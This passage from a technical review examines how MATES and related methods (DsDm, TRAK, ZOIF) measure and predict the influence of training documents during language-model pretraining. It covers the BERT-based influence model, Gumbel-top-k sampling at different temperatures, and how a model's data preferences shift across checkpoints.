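where $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shrunken gradients, the rows of $\Phi$ are the shrunken gradients of all training documents, and $p_i$ is the average probability the model gives to the correct tokens of document $i$. It has the same shape as the classical influence function. There is a gradient on each side and a correction for the rest of the corpus in the middle, and the last factor gives more weight to documents the model predicts badly.

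Shrinking the gradients makes this calculation practical. For a model with 125 million parameters, the matrix in the middle would otherwise have about $1.6\times10^{16}$ entries and take up some 62 petabytes at four bytes each. Engstrom and colleagues give the size as 500 terabytes, which appears to be a mistake. They reduced each gradient to 16,384 numbers, so the matrix takes up about one gigabyte.

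Park and colleagues tested their scores by training models on random subsets of the data. They added up the scores of the examples in each subset and checked whether the sums correctly ranked the models' actual outputs. On an image task and a language task, TRAK matched the regression method while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Earlier estimators based on influence functions did much worse on the same neural networks. These results are more direct evidence than Koh and Liang's small classifier that the classical formula is unreliable for networks of ordinary size, but the tests used finished models and did not cover one-step probes.

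Engstrom and colleagues computed the scores on four proxy models of 125 million parameters, each trained on a random 38% of C4. They then calculated a gradient for each of C4's 217 million sequences on each proxy. The whole procedure took about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes, nearly three quarters of them for those gradients. Because gradients take more compute on larger models, they did not repeat the procedure for those models and instead used the proxies' selections to train models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The selections helped the larger models too, so a much smaller model can identify useful text for a larger one.

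But the proxies never change, so a document gets the same score whether the model being trained has just begun or nearly finished. In the one-parameter example, a fixed score would be wrong for each document at some point in training. However, each proxy had trained on 84 billion tokens, a very large amount for its size, so it was closer to the settled state that the theory requires than any model MATES probes.

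### Do measured influences pick better data?

Yu and colleagues compared the approaches by training a model on the documents each would choose. They took a 410-million-parameter model at 40,000 steps and trained it for 200 more in a decay stage, a final run in which the learning rate drops to a sixteenth of its value. This stage needs only about 100,000 sequences, so they could choose them by measured influence instead of predicted influence. They averaged accuracy over nine tasks, once with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and once with two.

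| Selection by | Zero-shot average | Two-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| Measured influence | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Predicted influence (MATES) | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| DsDm | 44.8% | 45.6% |

The order is what one would hope for, and a difference of 0.8 points is large after only 200 steps. Yu and colleagues call it significant. The standard errors they report for each task imply a sampling error of about 0.45 points in each zero-shot average if the tasks are independent, so the lead over DsDm is suggestive but could be partly luck. The gap of 0.2 between measured and predicted influence is too small to interpret. DsDm scored highest on one zero-shot task, BoolQ, with 60.3% against 58.9% for measured influence.

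Measured influence differs from DsDm in both the model and the method, since it uses the current model instead of an older proxy and a real training step instead of a chain of approximations. Yu and colleagues think both differences contribute to the result. Applying TRAK to the current model would separate their effects, but it would take a lot of compute.

Yu and colleagues used batches of 16 documents to check whether separate scores still apply in a batch, and the same batches help show whether the oversized step in a single probe distorts the ranking. They divided each batch's effect among its documents using LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and pushes small ones to zero. The penalty is useful because there were as many unknown effects as batches, and each document appeared in only about 16 batches. The recovered ranking largely agreed with the one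 from single probes, so the oversized step doesn't seem to change the ranking much, at least compared with batches of 16.

### Estimating influence without gradients

A probe needs a backward pass, which computes gradients and requires keeping every layer's intermediate results in memory. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from forward passes alone, by running the model and reading off its loss.

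The method first estimates the reference gradient by shifting all the trainable parameters slightly in 30 random directions for each reference example and measuring the change in loss each time. Then, again using only loss values, it searches for $H^{-1}g_r$, the direction that Koh and Liang also compute once for all documents. Finally, it moves the parameters a short way in this direction and measures the change in loss on each candidate document. If the loss on a document rises along with the reference loss, training on that document should lower both.

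This method updates the parameters on the reference data and then measures the loss on the document, whereas a local probe does the reverse. Scoring each candidate then takes only two forward passes on the document, without running the reference data again.

The random nudges give only a crude estimate of a gradient in a space with millions of dimensions. He et al. prove a bound on the error that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to nudges. For their smallest model, with 70 million parameters and about 46,000 nudges, the bound permits an error dozens of times longer than any actual gradient. They also prove a more useful bound by assuming that only a few directions matter.

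He and colleagues tested ZOIF on instruction fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to follow requests, rather than on pretraining. They chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for each of five models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained all but the smallest model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Memory use fell in every case. For the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, scoring the candidates took 1.9 gigabytes instead of 3.1, and the search for the direction took 2.0 gigabytes instead of 15.8.

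The selections were of mixed quality. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best version of ZOIF averaged 52.0 over three tests, against 51.7 for LESS, 50.6 for TRAK and 49.7 for random selection. On Llama-3.2-1B it reached 44.0, above random selection at 41.9 but below LESS at 44.5 and TRAK at 45.7. He et al. also tried leaving out the Hessian, which turns the method into a forward-only estimate of first-order utility. This scored 51.7 on Qwen and 42.9 on Llama, a little below the best version on each model but no worse than some of the versions that kept a curvature correction. These results mildly support using a probe that ignores curvature in the training loss, though they come from a different kind of training.

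He and colleagues also used models that had not converged. They note that the classical interpretation requires a gradient near zero, and that they skipped the extra training that would have brought their models closer to it. They call the result a local proxy for influence, a term that also fits a MATES probe.

Even when it needs less memory, scoring a whole pretraining corpus would take too long. With Qwen3-0.6B, scoring the 200,000 candidates took about 32 hours, compared with 40 hours using gradients. At that speed, scoring the 25.6 million candidates in one stage of MATES would take about 169 days.

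## How does a small model learn to predict influence for the whole corpus?

Probing every candidate would take too long, so MATES trains a second network to predict influence from a document's text. How well MATES selects data then depends on how closely the predicted ranking matches the measured one, and on how it uses the ranking to choose training data.

### The training loop

Yu and colleagues used the same settings for their 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. A run of 50,000 steps goes as follows.

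1. Train the main model for 10,000 steps on randomly chosen documents.
2. Run a local probe on each of 80,000 held-out documents, which come from the same kind of text as the training corpus.
3. Set aside a tenth of the measurements as a test, and fine-tune BERT-base on the other 72,000. The result is the data influence model.
4. Use it to score every document in the candidate pool.
5. Keep 20% of the pool, in a random draw that favours high scores.
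6. Train the main model for 10,000 steps on batches taken at random from the kept documents, so that it sees each of them about once.
7. Go back to step 2, but probe only 20,000 documents and continue training the existing influence model instead of starting again from BERT.

The first stage trains on randomly selected data so that the probes measure influence on a model that has already learned something. A network with random parameters can't yet predict even common words, so the documents that help it most at step 0 may differ from the ones that help it most later.

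The rounds of probing at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 add up to 140,000 probes. Yu and colleagues report 160,000 in total, which implies another round at step 50,000, presumably to choose text for the 200-step decay stage that follows. The learning rate is constant from step 2,000 to step 50,000, so probes at different stages differ because the model has changed, not because the steps have become smaller.

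The published algorithm draws from the whole training corpus at every stage and has no rule to remove documents that the main model has already trained on. A document whose score stays high could therefore be selected in several stages. The influence model learns only from documents that the main model has never trained on, so it may overestimate the value of training on a document again.

### The network

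In 2018, Google researchers released BERT-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. It has 110 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the smaller of the two main models. For each token it produces a hidden state, a list of 768 numbers that represents the token in its context.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, but the training sequences have 1,024. Yu and colleagues therefore split each sequence into two chunks, run BERT on each separately, and average all the hidden states from the last layer. The average, $h(x)$, is again a list of 768 numbers. One linear output turns it into a score:

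$$\Theta(x) = w \cdot h(x), \qquad h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar h_1 + \bar h_2\big),$$

where $w$ is a list of 768 learned weights and $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$ are the averages for the two chunks. Training adjusts $w$ and BERT's own parameters to minimise the squared error,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\Theta(x_i) - z_i\big)^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{I_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Here $I_i$ is the measured influence of document $i$, and $z_i$ is its normalised value. Yu and colleagues don't define the normalisation, so the formula shows the usual one, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$. For the 410-million-parameter model at 50,000 steps, the standard deviation was 0.114, so a document with an influence 0.228 above the mean would have a target of 2.

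The training is short, with about 1,400 updates in the first round (five passes over 72,000 examples in batches of 256) and about 350 in each later round.

Normalising keeps the targets on one scale as the main model's influences grow or shrink, which makes it easier to carry the influence model from one stage to the next. It also discards the original zero point, so a score of 0 means that a document has average influence, which can be harmful. This is probably a small problem with a selection ratio of 20%, because 46% of the documents probed at 50,000 steps had a positive influence, so a perfectly ranked top fifth would contain only helpful ones.

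Because the output is linear, a sequence's score is the average of the scores of its two halves, so a sequence that joins a useful article to a page of boilerplate gets a middling score. The split also prevents the model from using any connection between the halves, such as a name in the first that explains a pronoun in the second. This is a somewhat awkward limitation when the reference data are LAMBADA passages, which test whether a model can use distant context.

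### What the influence model has no access to

The influence model takes only text as input. It doesn't receive the main model's parameters, gradients or losses, or the reference passages. All its information about the main model and the reference passages comes from the measured influences it trains on. If the main model has just learned to handle recipes and gains nothing more from them, the influence model's scores for recipes will stay high until a new round of probes includes enough low-influence recipes to correct them.

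The influence model also can't detect that one passage is easy for the main model and a similar one is hard, unless the difference correlates with something in the wording. Gradient methods such as OPUS can detect this because they run the main model on each candidate.

The influence model reads one document at a time, so it can't account for near-copies among the selected documents. Group-MATES, whose conference version is titled *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, adds learned weights for the relationships between documents.

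Accepting these limits makes scoring faster. A score that depends only on text needs one pass through a small network, and many machines can share the work without copies of the main model. DAiSy simplifies scoring further by replacing the network with a linear formula.

### What does a rank correlation of 0.7 mean?

Yu and colleagues test each influence model on the 10% of measurements they set aside. They report the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured influence, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation reached about 0.7 at 40,000 steps. In slides on the work, they say the influence model approximates measured influence "(almost) losslessly".

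A rank correlation is hard to interpret directly, because selection depends on how many documents land on the right side of a cut. The same problem comes up in hiring. In 1939, Taylor and Russell worked out what share of the applicants an employer picks with an imperfect test will succeed in the job. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for personnel selection, gives their formula. For a cut at the top 20% it becomes

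$$\text{share correctly selected} = \frac{P(X \ge c,\ Y \ge c)}{0.20}, \qquad c = 0.84,$$

where $X$ is the predicted influence and $Y$ the measured influence, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $c$ is the value that a fifth of documents exceed.

The formula assumes that $X$ and $Y$ follow a joint normal distribution, and it uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $r$ instead of the Spearman correlation $\rho_s$. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) gives the relation between the two under that assumption. Solved for $r$, it is

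$$r = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi \rho_s}{6}\right),$$

so a Spearman correlation of 0.7 corresponds to $r \approx 0.72$. The table below is a calculated illustration and not a result from MATES. It shows what a strict cut at the top fifth of predictions would select.

| Spearman correlation | Selected documents truly in the top fifth | Selected documents below the median | Average influence of selected documents, in standard deviations above the mean |
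|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 21% | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 9% | 1.00 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 0% | 1.40 |

At 0.7, more than four in ten of the selected documents don't belong in the top fifth. That would be about 2.2 million of the 5.12 million sequences that MATES keeps in one stage. But most of these would rank just below the top fifth, and only about one in eleven of all the selected documents would be worse than the median document. The selection would still have about 72% of the average advantage that perfect predictions would give. An influence model with this accuracy is clearly useful, but "almost losslessly" overstates how well it ranks documents.

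The phrase is based on a different comparison, the 200-step decay experiment, in which the gap in accuracy between measured and predicted influence was too small to interpret. This suggests that errors in the ranking do limited harm over such a short run, though it can't show that the predictions lost nothing.

The figure of 0.7 may also be too high. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 for LAMBADA in an experiment that compared different reference data on the 410-million-parameter model at 50,000 steps. They don't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that they trained a new influence model for each reference set there instead of continuing from an earlier stage. At a correlation of 0.50, a strict cut would keep only about half the advantage of perfect predictions.

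Real influences may not follow a normal distribution either. If a few documents have very large effects, the result depends on whether the influence model identifies them, and a correlation over all documents is a poor measure of that.

### More measurements, a better start or a larger network

Yu and colleagues trained the influence model on between 1,000 and 80,000 measurements made at 40,000 steps, starting from either the original BERT or the previous stage's influence model. Training that started from the previous stage's model took less than half as many new measurements to reach the same correlation.

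This is why MATES can use only 20,000 probes in each round after the first. Running the first round's 80,000 probes in all five rounds would take 400,000 probes instead of 160,000. Each probe takes 2.5 seconds for the 1-billion-parameter model, so using fewer avoids about 7 GPU-days of probing in a run that takes 32 GPU-days of pretraining.

The comparison counts only new measurements. By 40,000 steps, the continuing model had already trained on most of 120,000 older measurements from three earlier versions of the main model. These were out of date but still helped, so some of what makes a document useful must carry over from one stage to the next. Some of the benefit may also come from BERT learning the task itself, which is quite different from filling in missing words.

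Larger influence models were generally more accurate, in tests of BERT versions from about 5 million parameters up to BERT-large, which has over 300 million. The improvement levelled off at BERT-large, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the available measurements and training method were not enough to exploit its extra capacity. A larger model also needs more computation to process the whole candidate pool at every stage, and with BERT-base this step already takes more computation than the probes. BERT-base is therefore a sensible compromise, though a 2018 model is unlikely to be the best possible choice. Yu and colleagues leave stronger influence models to future work.

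### Drawing documents at random, in proportion to their scores

Having scored the pool, MATES could simply keep the top fifth. Instead it draws documents at random without replacement, with better chances for higher scores. The chance that document $i$ is the first one drawn is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\Theta(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\Theta(x_j)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the scores matter. As $\tau$ approaches 0 the draw turns into a strict cut, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches a uniform lottery.

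For example, MATES might have to keep two of three documents, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first document has a 66.5% chance (7.39/11.11) of being drawn first. A temperature of 2 halves the scores before the exponentials are taken.

| Score | First pick, $\tau=1$ | Among the two kept, $\tau=1$ | First pick, $\tau=2$ | Among the two kept, $\tau=2$ |
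|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 94.7% | 50.6% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 75.5% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 18.6% | 46.0% |

An item's chance of being kept is not proportional to its chance of being picked first. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) point out in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that if you draw as many items as the pool contains, every item is included, whatever its score.

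Carrying out such a draw literally would be slow. After each pick, a program would have to remove the document, recalculate the chances of all those that remain, and pick again, 5.12 million times. The Gumbel-top-$k$ method gets the same result in one pass. It adds a separate random number to each score and keeps the $k$ highest totals:

$$\frac{\Theta(x_i)}{\tau} + G_i, \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log U_i),$$

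with $U_i$ a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The $G_i$ follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the three documents draw $U$ values of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The noise terms are then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and at temperature 1 the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. The first two documents have the highest totals, so MATES would keep them. Different draws could have put the third document in the top two.

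Kool and colleagues prove that the order of the totals has exactly the probabilities of the slow procedure. For an ordered selection $i_1, \dots, i_k$, with scores $\phi_i = \Theta(x_i)/\tau$,

$$P(i_1, \dots, i_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\phi_{i_j}}}{\sum_{\ell \in R_j} e^{\phi_\ell}},$$

where $R_j$ is the set of documents still in the pool before pick $j$. Gumbel noise is essential here, because noise of another shape, such as a normal distribution, would in general give different probabilities. The method suits a large corpus well, since each document needs only its own score and one random number, and different machines can handle different parts of the pool.

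### Why keep some randomness?

A strict cut by score isn't necessarily the best choice, because the scores aren't fully accurate, the documents' effects don't exactly add up, and the main model changes as it trains. A strict cut can fill the selection with similar documents, while random draws let some other kinds of text through. Random draws also hedge against mistaken predictions and scores that go out of date during the 10,000 steps.

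The temperature has a precise meaning as a compromise between score and variety. Over a pool of $n$ documents, the first-pick probabilities above are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_i p_i\,\Theta(x_i)\; -\; \tau \sum_i p_i \log(n\,p_i).$$

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the temperature is the penalty per unit of divergence. Wettig and colleagues, who used the same sampling rule for QuRating, connect it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards higher rewards but penalises it for moving too far from where it started.

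In their experiments, models trained on a strict cut predicted ordinary held-out text less well than a model trained on random documents. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens selected from 260 billion. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better), was 8.96 for random documents, between 10.53 and 11.54 for strict cuts on the four quality ratings, and between 8.90 and 8.93 for sampling at temperature 2. Average accuracy on ten tasks was also higher with sampling than with a strict cut for three of the four ratings. The gap was largest for required expertise, at 46.0% against 43.9%, while for educational value the two methods tied at 46.7%.

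QuRating's scores measure quality as a reader would judge it, so the result may not carry over to predicted influence. To test temperature directly, Yu and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model from step 40,000 to step 50,000 with each of three temperatures and averaged its accuracy over nine tasks.

| Temperature | Zero-shot average | Two-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict cut) | 45.2% | 45.5% |
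| 1 | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 45.4% |

Temperature 1 scored highest in both tests. Yu and colleagues explain that a strict cut reduces diversity, while a temperature of 2 gives too little weight to quality. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each temperature had only one run, and the sampling error of each zero-shot average is about 0.45 points. In addition, about three fifths of temperature 1's zero-shot lead over either alternative comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which temperatures 0, 1 and 2 scored 57.4%, 60.6% and 56.2%.

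A temperature of 1 is also more random than it may sound. A regression that minimises squared error gives cautious predictions, whose spread is smaller than that of the values it predicts. With a correlation of about 0.7, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 instead of 1. Assuming normally distributed scores with that spread, a draw of 20% at temperature 1 would have these results:

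| Predicted influence | Chance of selection, sampling at $\tau=1$ | Chance of selection, strict cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 53% | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 31% | 100% |
| Average | 17% | 0% |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 9% | 0% |

A calculation on the same assumptions also puts the average measured influence of the selected documents at about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at temperature 1 and 0.2 at temperature 2, compared with 1.0 for a strict cut. So if the advantage of temperature 1 is real, MATES does better with a selection whose immediate gain, as predicted by its own scores, is less than half that of a strict cut. That would be hard to explain if the effects of documents simply added up and stayed the same throughout a stage.

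As a side effect, the sampling adapts to the accuracy of the influence model. When the text explains little of the measured influence, the predictions cluster near 0 and sampling becomes nearly uniform. A poor influence model therefore tends to waste the effort spent on it rather than fill the training set with badly chosen text. QuRating lacks this safeguard because Wettig and colleagues rescale their ratings to a standard deviation of 1 before sampling.

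### How much of the pool to keep

The number of documents a stage needs is fixed, so a lower selection ratio means choosing from a larger pool. Yu and colleagues tried ratios from 1/200 to 1/2. All of them beat random selection, with the smallest gains at the two ends of the range. The best ratio was lower for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 410-million one. They suggest that larger models may do well with a ratio of about 10% because they are less sensitive to a shift in the kind of text they train on, but this is a guess, since they compared only two model sizes.

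The result at 1/2 is weaker because keeping half the pool makes little use of the scores. Yu and colleagues attribute the result at 1/200 to a loss of diversity, but sampling at temperature 1 limits how selective MATES can become. With the spread assumed above, the average measured influence of the selected documents could not rise more than about 0.5 standard deviations above the pool's average, even with an endless pool, compared with 0.4 at a ratio of 1/5. A loss of diversity would be easier to believe with a strict cut, where the lowest selected score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

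Repetition may be part of the reason instead. A full stage at a ratio of 1/200 would need a pool of about a billion sequences, several times as many as C4 contains, so the test must have used a shorter run or repeated the same documents several times. Either way, there is little reason to use a very low ratio with these settings, because the influence model would have to process 40 times as much text as at 1/5 to find documents that are, by this estimate, only slightly better.

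## Do a model's data preferences change enough to need tracking?

A model's "data preferences" are the ranking of documents by their current influence. Refreshing the influence model takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile only if this ranking changes a lot during training. The measurements from MATES show that it does, but there is less evidence that frequent refreshes produce a better pretrained model.

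### The same documents at four checkpoints

Yu and colleagues probed their 1-billion-parameter model at four checkpoints and correlated the influences they measured at each pair.

| | Step 10,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20,000 | 0.413 | | |
| Step 30,000 | 0.505 | 0.522 | |
| Step 40,000 | 0.317 | 0.389 | 0.623 |

The correlations are all positive but well below 1, so only some documents stay useful. If influences follow a joint normal distribution, about half of the documents in the top fifth at step 30,000 are still there at step 40,000, compared with about a third of those in the top fifth at step 10,000. A fifth would remain by chance alone.

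The correlation between the influences at neighbouring checkpoints rises from 0.413 to 0.522 and then 0.623, which suggests that preferences change more slowly as training goes on. However, the influences at step 10,000 agree better with those at step 30,000 than with those at step 20,000, which doesn't fit a steady drift.

### Four documents that moved

Yu and colleagues illustrate the change with the ranks of four documents among 80,000, where 0 is the most helpful. The last column, which is calculated here and not taken from MATES, gives the rank that a document ranked that high at one checkpoint would typically have at the other, given the correlation between the two and assuming a normal distribution.

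| Document | Rank near the top | Rank at another checkpoint | Typical rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog retelling of the story of David and Jonathan | 0 at step 10,000 | 6,376 at step 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Wikipedia article on American football | 1 at step 20,000 | 22,998 at step 30,000 | 1,300 |
| Text on critical thinking in European universities | 3 at step 30,000 | 452 at step 40,000 | 600 |
| Forklift training page | 1 at step 40,000 | 5,954 at step 10,000 | 7,700 |

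A document at the very top of one ranking can hardly move except down, so a fall of several thousand places is less surprising than it may seem. Three of the four ranks are about what would be expected from the correlations. The exception is the football article, which had roughly a 3% chance of falling so far.

Yu and colleagues interpret the examples as a progression in which the model gains most from natural narrative at first, then from factual text, then from academic material, and finally from rare specialised knowledge. This is plausible, but four excerpts can't establish it, and they say that the examples may not cover every aspect of the selected data.

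### How much of the change is noise?

Correlations between checkpoints would fall short of 1 even if preferences never changed, because no measurement is perfectly repeatable. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same relation to work out how well a network's judgments of images could possibly match people's ratings.

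No paper seems to report how closely repeated probes of the same checkpoint correlate. An exact repeat, with the same documents, reference examples and optimiser state, should give a correlation of almost 1, since little in the procedure is random. A more useful test would probe the same documents again 50 or 100 steps later. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the parameters change from batch to batch, and some of the measured influence may reflect their particular values when the probes ran.

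The closest published figure to a repeat measurement comes from comparing single-document probes with batches of 16, whose rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.898. This is an imperfect substitute for a repeat because the regression that separates the documents in a batch adds its own errors, which lowers the correlation, and both rankings use the same model state, which raises it. Correcting for noise with 0.898 as the reliability at every checkpoint would raise the correlation between steps 10,000 and 40,000 only from 0.32 to 0.35, and the one between steps 30,000 and 40,000 from 0.62 to 0.69. If preferences didn't change, that much noise would typically move the top document of 80,000 down only a few places.

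The six correlations also allow a check that doesn't depend on knowing the reliability. Suppose that preferences never changed and that independent noise at each checkpoint caused all the disagreement. Each correlation would then be $a_i a_j$, with $a_i = \sqrt{R_i}$ for checkpoint $i$. Numbering the checkpoints 1 to 4, there are three ways to split them into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations should always give the same result, $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. The actual products are

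$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = 0.26, \qquad r_{13}\,r_{24} = 0.20, \qquad r_{14}\,r_{23} = 0.17.$$

With tens of thousands of documents, sampling error is far too small to explain these differences. The product is largest when both pairs are neighbours, as one would expect from real drift.

Noise could account for much of the disagreement late in training. If the reliability were as low as 0.62 at every checkpoint, the true correlation between steps 30,000 and 40,000 would be about 1, meaning the model's preferences had not changed between them. But the true correlation between steps 10,000 and 40,000 would be only about 0.51. So the preferences do change over the whole run, but it is uncertain how much they change in its last stages.

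It is also unclear how much these preferences depend on the particular training run that produced them. *f-INE* (2025) compared influence scores for the same examples over three runs with different random seeds. Scores from LESS, the gradient-similarity method, varied much more between runs than scores from the paper's own method, whose average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was 64% lower. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. But in tests that retrain models on subsets of the data, it also means a fixed budget covers fewer subsets, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

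### Frozen and refreshed influence models

Yu and colleagues also tested two data influence models that were never refreshed. They trained one on probes of the main model at step 10,000 and the other on probes at step 50,000. In both cases, the main model had been trained only on randomly selected text. The Spearman correlation between their predictions and the measured influence stayed below 0.5 at every checkpoint. For the refreshed influence model, the correlation rose during training and reached about 0.7 at step 40,000.

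A frozen model's age explains only part of this gap. The model frozen at step 10,000 should be much the same as the one MATES starts with, yet it scored below 0.5 even on the checkpoint it learned from. Influence therefore seems easier to predict later in training. The refreshed model has also learned from more measurements, but that probably explains less of the gap. The probes for the model frozen at step 50,000 came from a separate run on random text, so its measurements differ from those used by MATES in both their timing and the training history behind them.

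The effect on the main model is harder to quantify. Yu and colleagues describe a "notable performance drop" with both frozen selectors, especially early on, but they plot the accuracies without giving figures. The plot's axis runs from 43% to 47%, so the drop can't be much more than four points and is probably much smaller. For comparison, MATES with refreshes finishes 1.3 points ahead of random selection for the 410-million-parameter model.

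The early drop is somewhat odd, because MATES and the selector frozen at step 10,000 should choose text the same way until MATES has its first refresh at step 20,000. Any difference between them before then would have to come from chance or some detail of the set-up. The selector frozen at step 50,000, though, could do real harm early on by choosing text suited to a much more advanced model.

### Would more frequent refreshes help?

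If preferences change a lot within 10,000 steps, shorter update intervals should give better models. Yu and colleagues tested this on the 410-million-parameter model, training it from the MATES checkpoint at step 40,000 to step 50,000.

| Refresh interval | Zero-shot average | Two-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| 2,500 steps | 45.6% | 46.0% |

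Refreshing four times as often produced no measurable gain. The zero-shot averages differ by much less than the sampling error of about 0.45 points, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the model's data preferences may not change dramatically within 5,000 steps.

This result counts against the need for close tracking, but only at the end of the run, when preferences appear to change most slowly. Nobody has reported the same test between steps 10,000 and 20,000, when the correlations suggest more frequent refreshes are most likely to help. Sampling at temperature 1 may also hide a benefit, since better scores then change the selected text only slightly. The test didn't include intervals longer than 10,000 steps, so it remains unclear how rarely one could refresh without losing accuracy.

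### Why a helpful example can become harmful

Experiments on a much smaller network show how such changes can arise. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to list the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it is learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" improves its answers for "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, the same example makes those answers worse.

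Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without individual examples and comparing the losses throughout training. When they removed examples only for short periods, the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the estimated peak of influence. This is good evidence that timing can matter in itself, although a linear network trained on a handful of objects is very different from a language model trained on web text. In language models, they found that the influence between certain tokens, such as delimiters, changed suddenly at known stages of learning.

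In larger experiments, the value of whole kinds of text changes during training. In *TiKMiX*, a ByteDance project, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of entire domains of pretraining data on several validation tasks. The estimates changed as training progressed, and in different ways for models of different sizes. Measurement error is a less likely explanation here, because combining many documents should cancel much of the noise in their individual scores. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that the best mixture of domains depends on how far training has progressed. But a developer could follow such changes by adjusting a few proportions, without rescoring every document.

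### Progress towards the finished model

Influence on a reference loss depends on the choice of reference data, so a change in measured influence might be particular to LAMBADA. In August 2026, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, proposed a measure that needs no reference data. It scores a training step by how much closer it brings the parameters to their values at the end of the run:

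$$C_t = \|\theta^* - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\,\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^* - \theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the final set of parameters, $\Delta_t$ is the change made by step $t$, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the squared length of a list of numbers. A step scores well if it points towards the final parameters and isn't so long that it overshoots. To score single examples, Nishida and colleagues assume plain stochastic gradient descent and treat every step between two saved checkpoints as if it started from the earlier checkpoint.

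They applied the measure to 18 public training runs with 154 checkpoints each. The runs include six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and repeats from the PolyPythia collection with different random seeds. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, texts on science and computing were common among the lowest-scoring 5% in the first half of training and became less common later, while literature became more common. The share of examples that pushed the model away from its final parameters rose from at most about 1% in the first half of the run to 8–10% near the end.

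The pattern was similar in the larger models, but in the two smallest, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the share of science and computing among the lowest-scoring documents rose towards the end. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. At a given size, random seeds made little difference, apart from one 410-million-parameter run in which training had failed. Changing the order of the data had a slightly larger effect than changing the initial parameters. The similarity across seeds is evidence that the broad changes aren't an accident of one run, but it applies to the proportions of subjects, not the ranks of individual documents.

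The shift from literature to science resembles the progression in the MATES examples but gives little support for it. When Nishida and colleagues scored the same training examples by first-order utility for held-out text, which is closer to what MATES measures, they didn't consistently find the shift. Scores depended heavily on the subject of the held-out text. Early in training, for instance, scientific examples scored highest when the held-out text was scientific but were common among the lowest-scoring examples when it was literary.

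The scores also depend on which checkpoint is treated as final. Replacing the final parameters, at step 143,000, with those from step 140,000 barely changed the rankings, but using step 30,000 gave an average Spearman correlation of −0.55 with the original scores. Much of that reversal follows from how the scores are defined, because four of the five periods tested came after step 30,000, so the measure gave higher scores to data that moved the model back towards an earlier state. The approximation for single examples is weakest early in training. In the smallest model, its Spearman correlation with the exact score was 0.59 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.95 after 100,000.

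The two sets of experiments also cover very different lengths of training. Each Pythia run used 300 billion tokens, in batches four times as large as those in MATES. A full MATES run of 50,000 steps therefore covers about as much text as the first 12,500 of Pythia's 143,000 steps. It ends long before science and computing gain ground in the larger Pythia models.

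## What does it cost to keep track of the model, and can it be made cheaper?

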